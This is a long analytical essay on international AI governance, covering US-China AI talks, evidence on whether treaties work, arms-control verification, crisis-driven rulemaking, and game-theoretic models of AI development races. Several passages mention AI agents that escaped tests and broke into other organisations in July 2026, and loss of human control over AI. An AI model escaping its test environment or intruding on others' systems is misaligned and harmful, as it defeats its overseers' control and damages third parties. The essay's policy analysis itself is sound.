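The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned that people could lose control of their future. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control and said, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal.

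The administration has made roughly three arguments. Kratsios argues that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. Trump argues that global rules would sacrifice AI's benefits. At a Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

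Kratsios has a point about early rules. A treaty that fixed technical limits in 2023 would already be out of date, and it would be hard to correct because many governments would have to agree to the change. The UN's work on computer security supports this view. The Indian Express article reports that a UN expert group first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The group then deadlocked, and the General Assembly split the talks into an American-backed track and a Russian-backed one. The permanent body that replaced them still cannot make binding rules.

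But his argument is not a reason to reject most of what the 20 governments requested. Outside testing and shared incident reports help people understand a technology, so if ignorance is the problem, governments should want more of both. The argument about the American lead is also incomplete, because the systems that broke into other organisations in July were American.

Those who find voluntary rules insufficient point first to the companies' incentives. In the IPS Journal article, a former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, complains that the executives who warned the Security Council are racing to build the systems they warn about. The writer wants an international body with mandatory risk registers and an emergency procedure, and thinks governments can act fast when they choose to, as they did when they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks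 of the 1970s.

The article's most useful suggestion is to stop countries from vetoing criticism of themselves. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, experts write a report on each country and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country concerned cannot block it. A similar rule for AI would at least let an international body publish unwelcome findings. It would not help with a country that never joined, and the article concedes that few governments have an AI authority that could represent them.

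The Indian Express article proposes several layers of regulation instead of a single treaty. Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding laws, agreed thresholds would trigger tests, and companies would have to report incidents across borders. Inspections would cover only the most capable systems and would rely on monitoring the computing power that goes into them. The writer admits that none of this would work without China, whose freely downloadable models are already used in applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

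China says it wants international rules. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a UN-centred system and criticise export controls as a zero-sum policy that leaves less room for cooperation. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Some of this is surely sincere, but a consensus-based UN process would also give China a say over American companies and let it block rules it disliked. China did not sign the September call either.

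### Washington and Beijing

The American government does negotiate about AI with China, whose laboratories compete most closely with its own. The two countries held their first official AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

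The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Each described the incident channel in one sentence that did not define what counts as an incident. Three days later China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

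An incident channel is a modest measure, but it does not require much trust. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, China might take this for an attack. Both countries would be safer if an American official could call at once to explain. Neither government would have to give up models or chips to make such a call. A government might still hesitate, because admitting an accident is embarrassing and reveals something about its systems to the other side. Nobody could check whether it had reported everything.

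Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge. Six days later, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

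Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

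The Czech article also raises the question of what counts as involvement. A commander might approve an operation once and leave thousands of individual strikes to software, or might have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least concerned a single, clearly defined decision. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work.

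The United States and China were due to hold the next session of their AI dialogue by the end of November and set it for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri urged them in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what came of it.

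## Which institutional designs have worked

Governments that want an AI agreement to include more than an incident channel have many precedents, since countries have concluded over 250,000 treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the statistical research on whether treaties work. A search of 24,096 records found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and these supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

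### Penalties, and treaties that work without them

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted every result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). Suppose one treaty raised trade by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another cut a pollutant by 2%, with a standard error of half a point. Their z-statistics are 2 and 4. The second is higher, although the effect is a tenth of the size, because a z-statistic measures how strong the evidence is that there was any effect. The meta-analysis therefore can't be used to estimate how much good a typical treaty does.

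Trade and finance treaties have consistently had their intended effects, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five areas, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

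*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, shows that it planned to compare treaties by subject and by enforcement before it had any results. So the team probably did not find the link by trying comparisons until one worked. But the link may not be causal. Governments may accept penalties only for promises they already expect to keep, in which case treaties with penalties would have better records even if nobody ever imposed one. Hard problems such as climate change also tend to get weak treaties, so failures caused by the difficulty of the problem can be wrongly attributed to the weakness of the treaty. The comparison could also understate the effect of penalties, if negotiators add them where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

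Researchers have argued about this kind of bias in finance, where treaties seem to work best. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied that these governments would mostly have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and found an effect close to Simmons's. As with the estimates for the nuclear treaty, this comparison corrects only for observable differences.

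The meta-analysis linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more harm than any other treaty, including a rise in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. That may be so, but every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, which leaves almost no countries for comparison. The rise in child labour may also reflect more careful counting by governments that joined.

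The success of trade treaties is easier to believe. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a separate meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, finds that the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor increased trade on average, though the estimates vary widely. Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. This is probably because breaking a trade deal hurts particular exporters, whose government can raise its own tariffs in return. Governments cannot similarly withhold clean air from a country that breaks an environmental treaty.

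Two other findings are more tentative. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The WTO, with 166 members, is a possible exception. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them around the time of signing rather than after ratification. Poirier thinks negotiations may change behaviour through news coverage and contact between officials. It is at least as plausible that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

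Treaties can also have an average effect of zero even when one of them worked very well, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which penalized countries that did not join.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In arms control, countries often refuse the inspections that would make an agreement credible. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals who disarmed equally could save much of that without changing the balance between them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why they don't, because a country can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

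In one mathematical model of arms control, a country may arm in secret while a rival watches it and can respond with force or by arming too. On this account, inspectors see more than the forbidden weapons, so an agreement must provide enough transparency to catch cheating without making the inspected country easy to attack.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. A country promises not to build a weapon, and its rival rewards it with concessions worth 100, the full amount the two countries save by avoiding an arms race. Cheating costs 5 and has a 10% chance of producing the weapon, which would be worth 300. If the attempt fails, the country keeps its concessions unless the rival has noticed the cheating.

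Suppose spies and satellites detect 5% of failed attempts. Cheating is then worth −5 + 30 + 85.5, or 110.5, so the country cheats. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, cheating is worth only 70, so the country keeps its promise. But inspectors also learn where the air defences are. If that knowledge would let the rival gain 120 by attacking, the whole saving of 100 is not enough to stop it. The country expects this and refuses the inspectors, even if it has nothing to hide.

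A state may resist arms inspections because they could reveal information that a rival can use against it. Coe and Vaynman found this worry in three periods that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore could not show that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The most successful limits of that period covered only the largest warships, which foreign spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

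Officials may use the risk of spying as a pretext for refusing inspectors they dislike on other grounds, and many scholars blame domestic politics, rather than spying, for the failure to reach agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side. Domestic politics may still matter in its own right. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, adds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

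Monitoring from outside avoids much of this problem. The scientists who traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China never had to enter a Chinese factory.

### Telling a weapon from a tool

How much an inspector must see depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that modern armies have used and rates each by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

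| | Few, specialised uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: agreements with several workable ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

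They call the last group a "dead zone". A net for collecting space debris looks much like a weapon for bringing down a satellite. Nuclear inspections were acceptable because an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the economy.

Military and civilian uses of a technology are easier to tell apart when the products differ physically. A warship differs from a cargo ship in shape and material, and disguising it makes it a worse warship. The way products are deployed can also distinguish them. American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in isolated underground silos. It also helps if converting a civilian product into a weapon is slow, because others then have a chance to notice.

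This theory explains the pattern well, but Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves from case studies whose outcomes they already knew. They also don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome. Governments banned biological weapons even though weapons work is very hard to tell from medical research, but they managed it only by leaving out inspections. The chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging, because its inspectors visit plants that make thousands of ordinary products.

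### Whether governments need a disaster first

Many people expect governments to overcome such obstacles only after a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight alone. They want governments to have draft agreements and trained institutions ready before a crisis, because the opportunity it creates closes as attention moves elsewhere.

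The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Governments could act this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident.

The 2008 financial crisis also fits. It led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, and to the Basel III rules for banks, which raised the minimum shareholders' equity from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer. Here too, the institutions were mostly in place before the crisis. The committee that wrote the rules dated from 1974, and the board replaced a weaker forum from 1999. Neither body can force countries to adopt the rules, so each government had to put them into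 its own law.

The WannaCry attack is a less convincing example. In May 2017, the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cyber authorities and clarifying what states may not do. But Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre seven months earlier, and the UN's voluntary norms on computer security date from 2015. The expert group behind those norms deadlocked a month after the attack.

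COVID-19 was a far bigger disaster, associated with nearly 15 million extra deaths by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization. The paper treats the response as a cautionary tale. Governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. They left its most disputed subject, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex, and no country could sign the agreement until the annex was finished.

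All of these are famous crises that people remember partly because of what followed. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis brings change, but their case studies cannot show how often one does. Several that changed little are easy to find:

- A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents nine years later, but only about 20 countries have ratified it.
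- The heatwave of 2003 killed around 70,000 people in Europe and led to better local warning systems, but not to a stronger climate treaty.
- After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed stricter binding rules for reactors. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force.

Of the comparisons, Fukushima weakens the thesis most, because it involved the same technology and international agency as Chernobyl. One difference is that governments were asked to report accidents after Chernobyl and to rebuild old reactors after Fukushima, which is far more expensive.

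Scientists and governments have also adopted some rules without a disaster. Biologists restricted genetic engineering before it had hurt anyone, and governments agreed to cut HFCs in 2016 after years of ordinary negotiation. A crisis seems able to speed up an agreement that experts have already drafted and that governments can afford. The AI break-ins of July 2026, four months after the paper appeared, led to company pauses, a voluntary accord and a non-binding statement. They hurt few people, so they provide little evidence of how governments would respond to a worse event.

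### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the seven cases on the features that most often come up in these arguments.

| Case | Who had to agree | Who paid | Was there a substitute? | Verification | Enforcement | Updating the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate treaties | Nearly 200 countries, by consensus | Each country, with limited aid for poorer ones | Expensive at first, cheaper now | Mainly national reports | Kyoto's penalty was easy to escape, Paris has none | New pledges every five years | Modest effect, emissions far above the goals |
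| Clean energy | One government at a time | Taxpayers and electricity customers | Yes, the policy paid for it | Sales records and electricity meters | Little needed, because subsidies rewarded results | Easy, sometimes too easy | Solar panels over 90% cheaper, fossil fuels still dominant |
| Ozone layer | 24 countries and a European bloc, later everyone | Companies and customers, plus a fund for poorer countries | Partly known, developed after the treaty | Production and trade figures, air measurements | Ban on trade with outsiders | Earlier deadlines without new ratification | About 99% of the chemicals gone |
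| Nuclear technology | Two superpowers, then most countries | Countries that gave up the bomb, allies that protected them | Alliances, for some | Inspectors who measure material | American pressure, UN sanctions subject to veto | Stronger inspections from 1997, but voluntary | Nine nuclear powers, treaty's share of the credit uncertain |
| Biotechnology | Scientists and funders for DNA research, most countries for weapons | Mainly researchers, through delays | Weakened bacteria for research | Funders' oversight for research, none for weapons | Loss of grants for research, veto for weapons | Easy for research, blocked for weapons | Research rules held, Soviet Union broke the weapons ban |
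| Factories and social media | One parliament or bloc at a time | Mill owners and poor families, now platforms | Adult workers in mills, few for social networks | Factory inspectors, platform audits | Fines and lawsuits | New laws, often slow | Shorter hours for children, unclear effect on social media |
| AI since 2023 | Companies one by one, the United States and China for anything global | Mostly companies | None obvious | Mostly companies' own reports | Fines in Europe and some American states | Companies rewrite their policies, laws take longer | Some pauses and disclosures, too early to judge |

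Most of the successes began with few decision-makers. A handful of governments made solar power cheap, and one American funding agency could set rules for most DNA research in the United States. The ozone treaty needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries used most of the chemicals it controlled. The size of the participating countries can matter more than their number. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* scores a treaty's membership by the members' share of the world economy, and gives the UN biodiversity convention only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States is not a member.

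In the cases that worked, somebody also had a reason to pay. The United States expected to gain far more from protecting the ozone layer than it would spend, and Germany hoped to build a solar industry. When a country had little to gain, as India did from the ozone treaty, others helped pay its costs. Successful rules were also usually easy to correct, and somebody outside the regulated group, such as a factory inspector or a chemist measuring the air, often checked compliance.

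Exceptions are easy to find. Clean energy needed almost no enforcement. The nuclear treaty probably did some good even though nearly every country belongs to it. Only a few companies make frontier AI, but there is not yet an agreement with penalties.

Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish which features caused success. Even if each of the table's six features were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven. The cases also influenced one another. Climate negotiators copied the ozone treaty's sequence of a general convention followed by a protocol with limits, but left out its trade ban. The disappointing result suggests the sequence was not why the ozone treaty worked, though the climate problem was also much harder.

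### One body or several

Countries must also decide whether to put a problem under one global institution or leave it to several that overlap. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the record of both in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Trade is fairly centralised under the WTO, while environmental governance is split among hundreds of treaties.

A central body has more power. It can also save money, which matters to poor countries that may be unable to send experts to a dozen meetings, and it can prevent treaties from working against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs, while the Kyoto Protocol listed them among the gases to cut. A single authority might have noticed the conflict sooner, though the narrower ozone treaty eventually dealt with HFCs itself.

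A powerful institution can also do damage outside its own field. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules. The ozone treaty's trade ban predates the WTO, and a climate club would need a similar measure.

Large institutions are also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach cuts of 38% among 125 parties. The comparison is a little unfair, because the number of possible pairs of parties had risen from 171 to 7,750 and the later talks covered much more than tariffs. Still, rules for a fast-moving technology could easily be out of date before that many governments agreed on them.

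A central body may be hard to reform once it exists, and companies need to lobby in only one place. Several bodies are less likely to all fail at once, though powerful countries can more easily afford to send people to all of them. Governments and companies can also choose the most convenient body, which may weaken the rules or let willing countries get around a deadlock.

The hardest choice is between wide membership and strict rules. Rabitz assumes that institutions generally do more good if they cover more and bind their members more tightly, but countries rarely accept both. Cihon and colleagues give the Paris Agreement as an example. Negotiators kept its legal duties light so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States left anyway. Splitting a problem into separate agreements would let a reluctant power join some of them. Environmental treaties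 that offer assistance or a way to settle disputes also tend to attract more members.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of AI problems could be better than several scattered ones, but that a badly designed one could be worse than having none. They advise watching whether existing bodies learn to work together before replacing them. The successes in the table are some evidence for starting with a narrow agreement and adding to it later, as the ozone treaty did.

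A central body could avoid some of the rigidity with a sunset clause, under which its rules expire unless members renew them. That would remove outdated rules, but it would also give any member that disliked a useful rule a regular chance to end it.

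## Where AI resembles climate change and where it does not

Any agreement on AI, whichever of these designs it uses, would have to get past whatever defeated the climate treaties. People who expect it to fail for the same reasons seldom write their argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The harms of AI fall on everyone, including people who had no part in building it.
2. The gains from pressing ahead go to the company or country that does so.
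3. Nobody knows at what point the technology becomes dangerous.
4. The companies that profit from it are rich enough to weaken any rule.
5. No authority can compel states to cooperate.

All five were true of climate change, and governments did far too little about it. They will therefore do too little about AI.

Most of the list also applied to ozone depletion. CFCs harmed people everywhere while their makers kept the profits, DuPont resisted limits for years, and there was no world government to impose them. Countries still agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The conclusion can therefore be false even when the premises are true, and the outcome depends a lot on how strongly each premise holds.

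### Who suffers if something goes wrong

In the ten-country example, a country that cleans up gets only a tenth of the benefit. AI developers may bear a larger share of the harm they cause. The break-ins of 2026 gave companies selfish reasons to pause, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would include their executives. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island accident because the public and regulators would turn against them.

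Other harms from AI are more like those from carbon dioxide emissions, in that they fall on people other than the company that causes them. A company that sells software to replace accountants, for example, does not pay the accountants' unemployment benefits. Daniel Raimi, who studies how energy transitions affect workers, warned in Resources in 2026 that AI could leave tens of millions of people without work, though he calls his view of how fast this could happen "somewhat amateur" and accepts that the extent of the job losses is disputed.

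Even a company that an AI catastrophe would destroy may take too much risk. It can reason that if it slows down, a less careful rival will build the same technology.

### Two laboratories in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of that reasoning. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 100%. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose 70% safety, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

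Suppose two labs have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither lab knows its own or its rival's. Each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of success. If one cuts its safety to 95%, its chance of winning the race rises to about 55%, but its AI then works only 95% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 52.1%. The other lab has the same reason to cut, and the table shows the result.

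| Safety level of both labs | Chance of disaster | Each lab's chance of success | A lab's chance if it alone cuts safety by 5 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 24.7% |

Both labs stop cutting at 50%, where the extra risk of disaster cancels out the better odds of winning. By then, each has halved its own chance of success, and half of such races end in disaster. Neither has gained a lead, because both cut by the same amount.

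For any number of teams, the stable level of safety in this version is

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Here n is the number of labs, µ is the range of their capabilities, and e is their enmity, which runs from 0 if a lab doesn't mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With five labs instead of two, safety falls to 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two labs were only half as hostile, both would choose full safety. A larger µ also increases safety, because winning then depends mostly on capability and a lab gains little by neglecting safety.

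### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when labs know each other's capabilities. For the two labs above, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when a rival is close behind. This result complicates the case for making AI companies more open.

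Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that it depends on how much luck there is in the race. In their version the better performer does not always win. Its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state so little that it stays careful.

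When capabilities are public, a state that learns it is far behind may give up and stop taking risks, while two states that learn they are nearly level will race harder. For the values plotted in the article, openness is safer than keeping capabilities private when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that a rival was just ahead of them and they sped up their own satellite programme. These examples make the theory easier to believe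 but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit. They also cite countries that stayed out of the nuclear race, many of which had an ally's protection or faced American pressure.

AI is hard to place on this scale. The leading companies seem closely matched, which makes openness about capabilities riskier. But a company could let outsiders check its safeguards without telling competitors how good its next model is.

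### What the race models leave out

In these models, every step towards safety slows a team down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. The models also leave out courts, regulators and customers, and each team chooses only once before the winner takes the only prize. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption and found that states take even less care when the loser's technology can also cause one. That version seems closer to AI, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests at more than one company.

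In a newer group of models, companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both go at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research would limit their profit growth to 5% a year. If getting ahead of it brings a constant risk of disaster of more than 5% a year, both firms would do better to slow down together.

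Firms may still not hold back, because a firm that speeds up alone takes business from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, as in a coordination game. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This result differs from the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because these firms can respond to each other's restraint, whereas the teams in the earlier model chose only once.

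Some AI executives describe their position as a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Executives risk little by saying this while no such agreement is on offer.

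Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In his model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that limited every lab's research equally would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less. He also calculates that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

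The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. His model is therefore useful for comparing policies, but we can learn very little from it about how dangerous the race really is.

Experiments on people offer only modest support for the models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, players took about as many unsafe moves when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. In a later, exploratory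 analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Each player's unsafe moves put only that player at risk, so the experiment did not directly test how people behave when a disaster would hit both players.

### Whether AI allows a second chance

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) makes the strongest claim that AI is the harder case. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) The essay argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas but turn into coordination games as the damage builds up, because a fisherman gains nothing by cheating once the sea is empty. Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so those that cooperate can punish those that don't. With AI, the essay argues, the reward for cheating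 does not shrink, one company may win permanently, and outsiders can't see how far ahead it is.

Nuclear weapons also offered a huge prize, yet countries still cooperated to some extent. act65 replies that a country that loses the AI race could not retaliate as a nuclear power can, that bomb tests are easier to detect than software development, and that diplomats had decades to build nuclear institutions.

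The essay is too hopeful about climate change. Climate damage has been building up since long before 1992, and cheaper solar panels have done more than that damage to change countries' behaviour. The essay may also be too gloomy about AI. Companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so they do interact repeatedly, unless one of them suddenly gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

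act65 also gives a good reason to doubt its own pessimism. A company gains nothing by winning if it loses control of what it has built. If the racers believed this was likely, they would want to stop together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. So a lot depends on whether safety researchers can produce evidence that convinces the companies themselves.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

Uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse in the chip game. The uncertainty is worse for AI because there is no agreed way to measure the danger.

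Many harms from AI have no threshold. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that fraud, job losses and automated crime would probably grow gradually as models improve, much as each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more damage. The main exception is the loss of human control over an AI system, which would have a threshold. Governments can limit the gradual harms without knowing where that threshold is, and each step they take would reduce the damage.

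*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, warns against choosing a number too eagerly. Many people came to believe that catastrophe would begin abruptly at 1.5°C of warming, which the science had never shown. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. For AI, the essay suggests asking which preparations would be useful whichever forecast proves right.

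### Companies that ask for rules

The AI industry has far more influence over research than the makers of CFCs had. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, reports that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022. At the time, around 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government spent on all non-military academic AI research.

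According to the essay, the companies and countries best placed to control AI are the least keen to do it, while those that most want rules have little influence. Companies want to sell their products, and most governments fear that rules would drive them abroad. Most international organisations admit only states, so the companies that matter most are left out. This is broadly right, but the EU now has a law with large fines, and the United States could regulate most of the leading companies without any other government's agreement. Its reluctance to do so is a choice based on the benefits and drawbacks of regulation, and a bad enough accident could change it.

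AI companies also differ from oil companies in that several have publicly asked for regulation. *To Address AI Risks* counts this as an advantage, because for decades few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted there was a problem. The Just Security essay suggests that large companies partly hope for friendly rules that raise their competitors' costs. Industry support can be both helpful and self-interested, as when DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs at a time when it could expect to sell the substitutes. But a company that wants regulation in general can still lobby against specific rules that would slow it down.

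Savage Minds' July 2026 essay *The Lesson for AI From Climate* argues that evidence does not change outcomes without power. It says that the UN's panel on AI copies the IPCC, and that emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC first reported. It also argues that companies will not restrain themselves, campaigners cannot force them to, and no government wants to. The essay therefore calls for a new generation of politicians to win elections and take control of governments within a decade.

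Emissions are a poor measure of what the IPCC achieved because they don't show what would have happened without it. Their growth has also slowed a great deal. The ozone treaty's panels were no more powerful than the IPCC, but the treaty let governments turn the panels' advice into earlier deadlines. So the author is right that a panel needs somebody with power to act on its findings. Replacing the political class seems a slow way to get somebody like that, and a new government would face the same foreign rivals.

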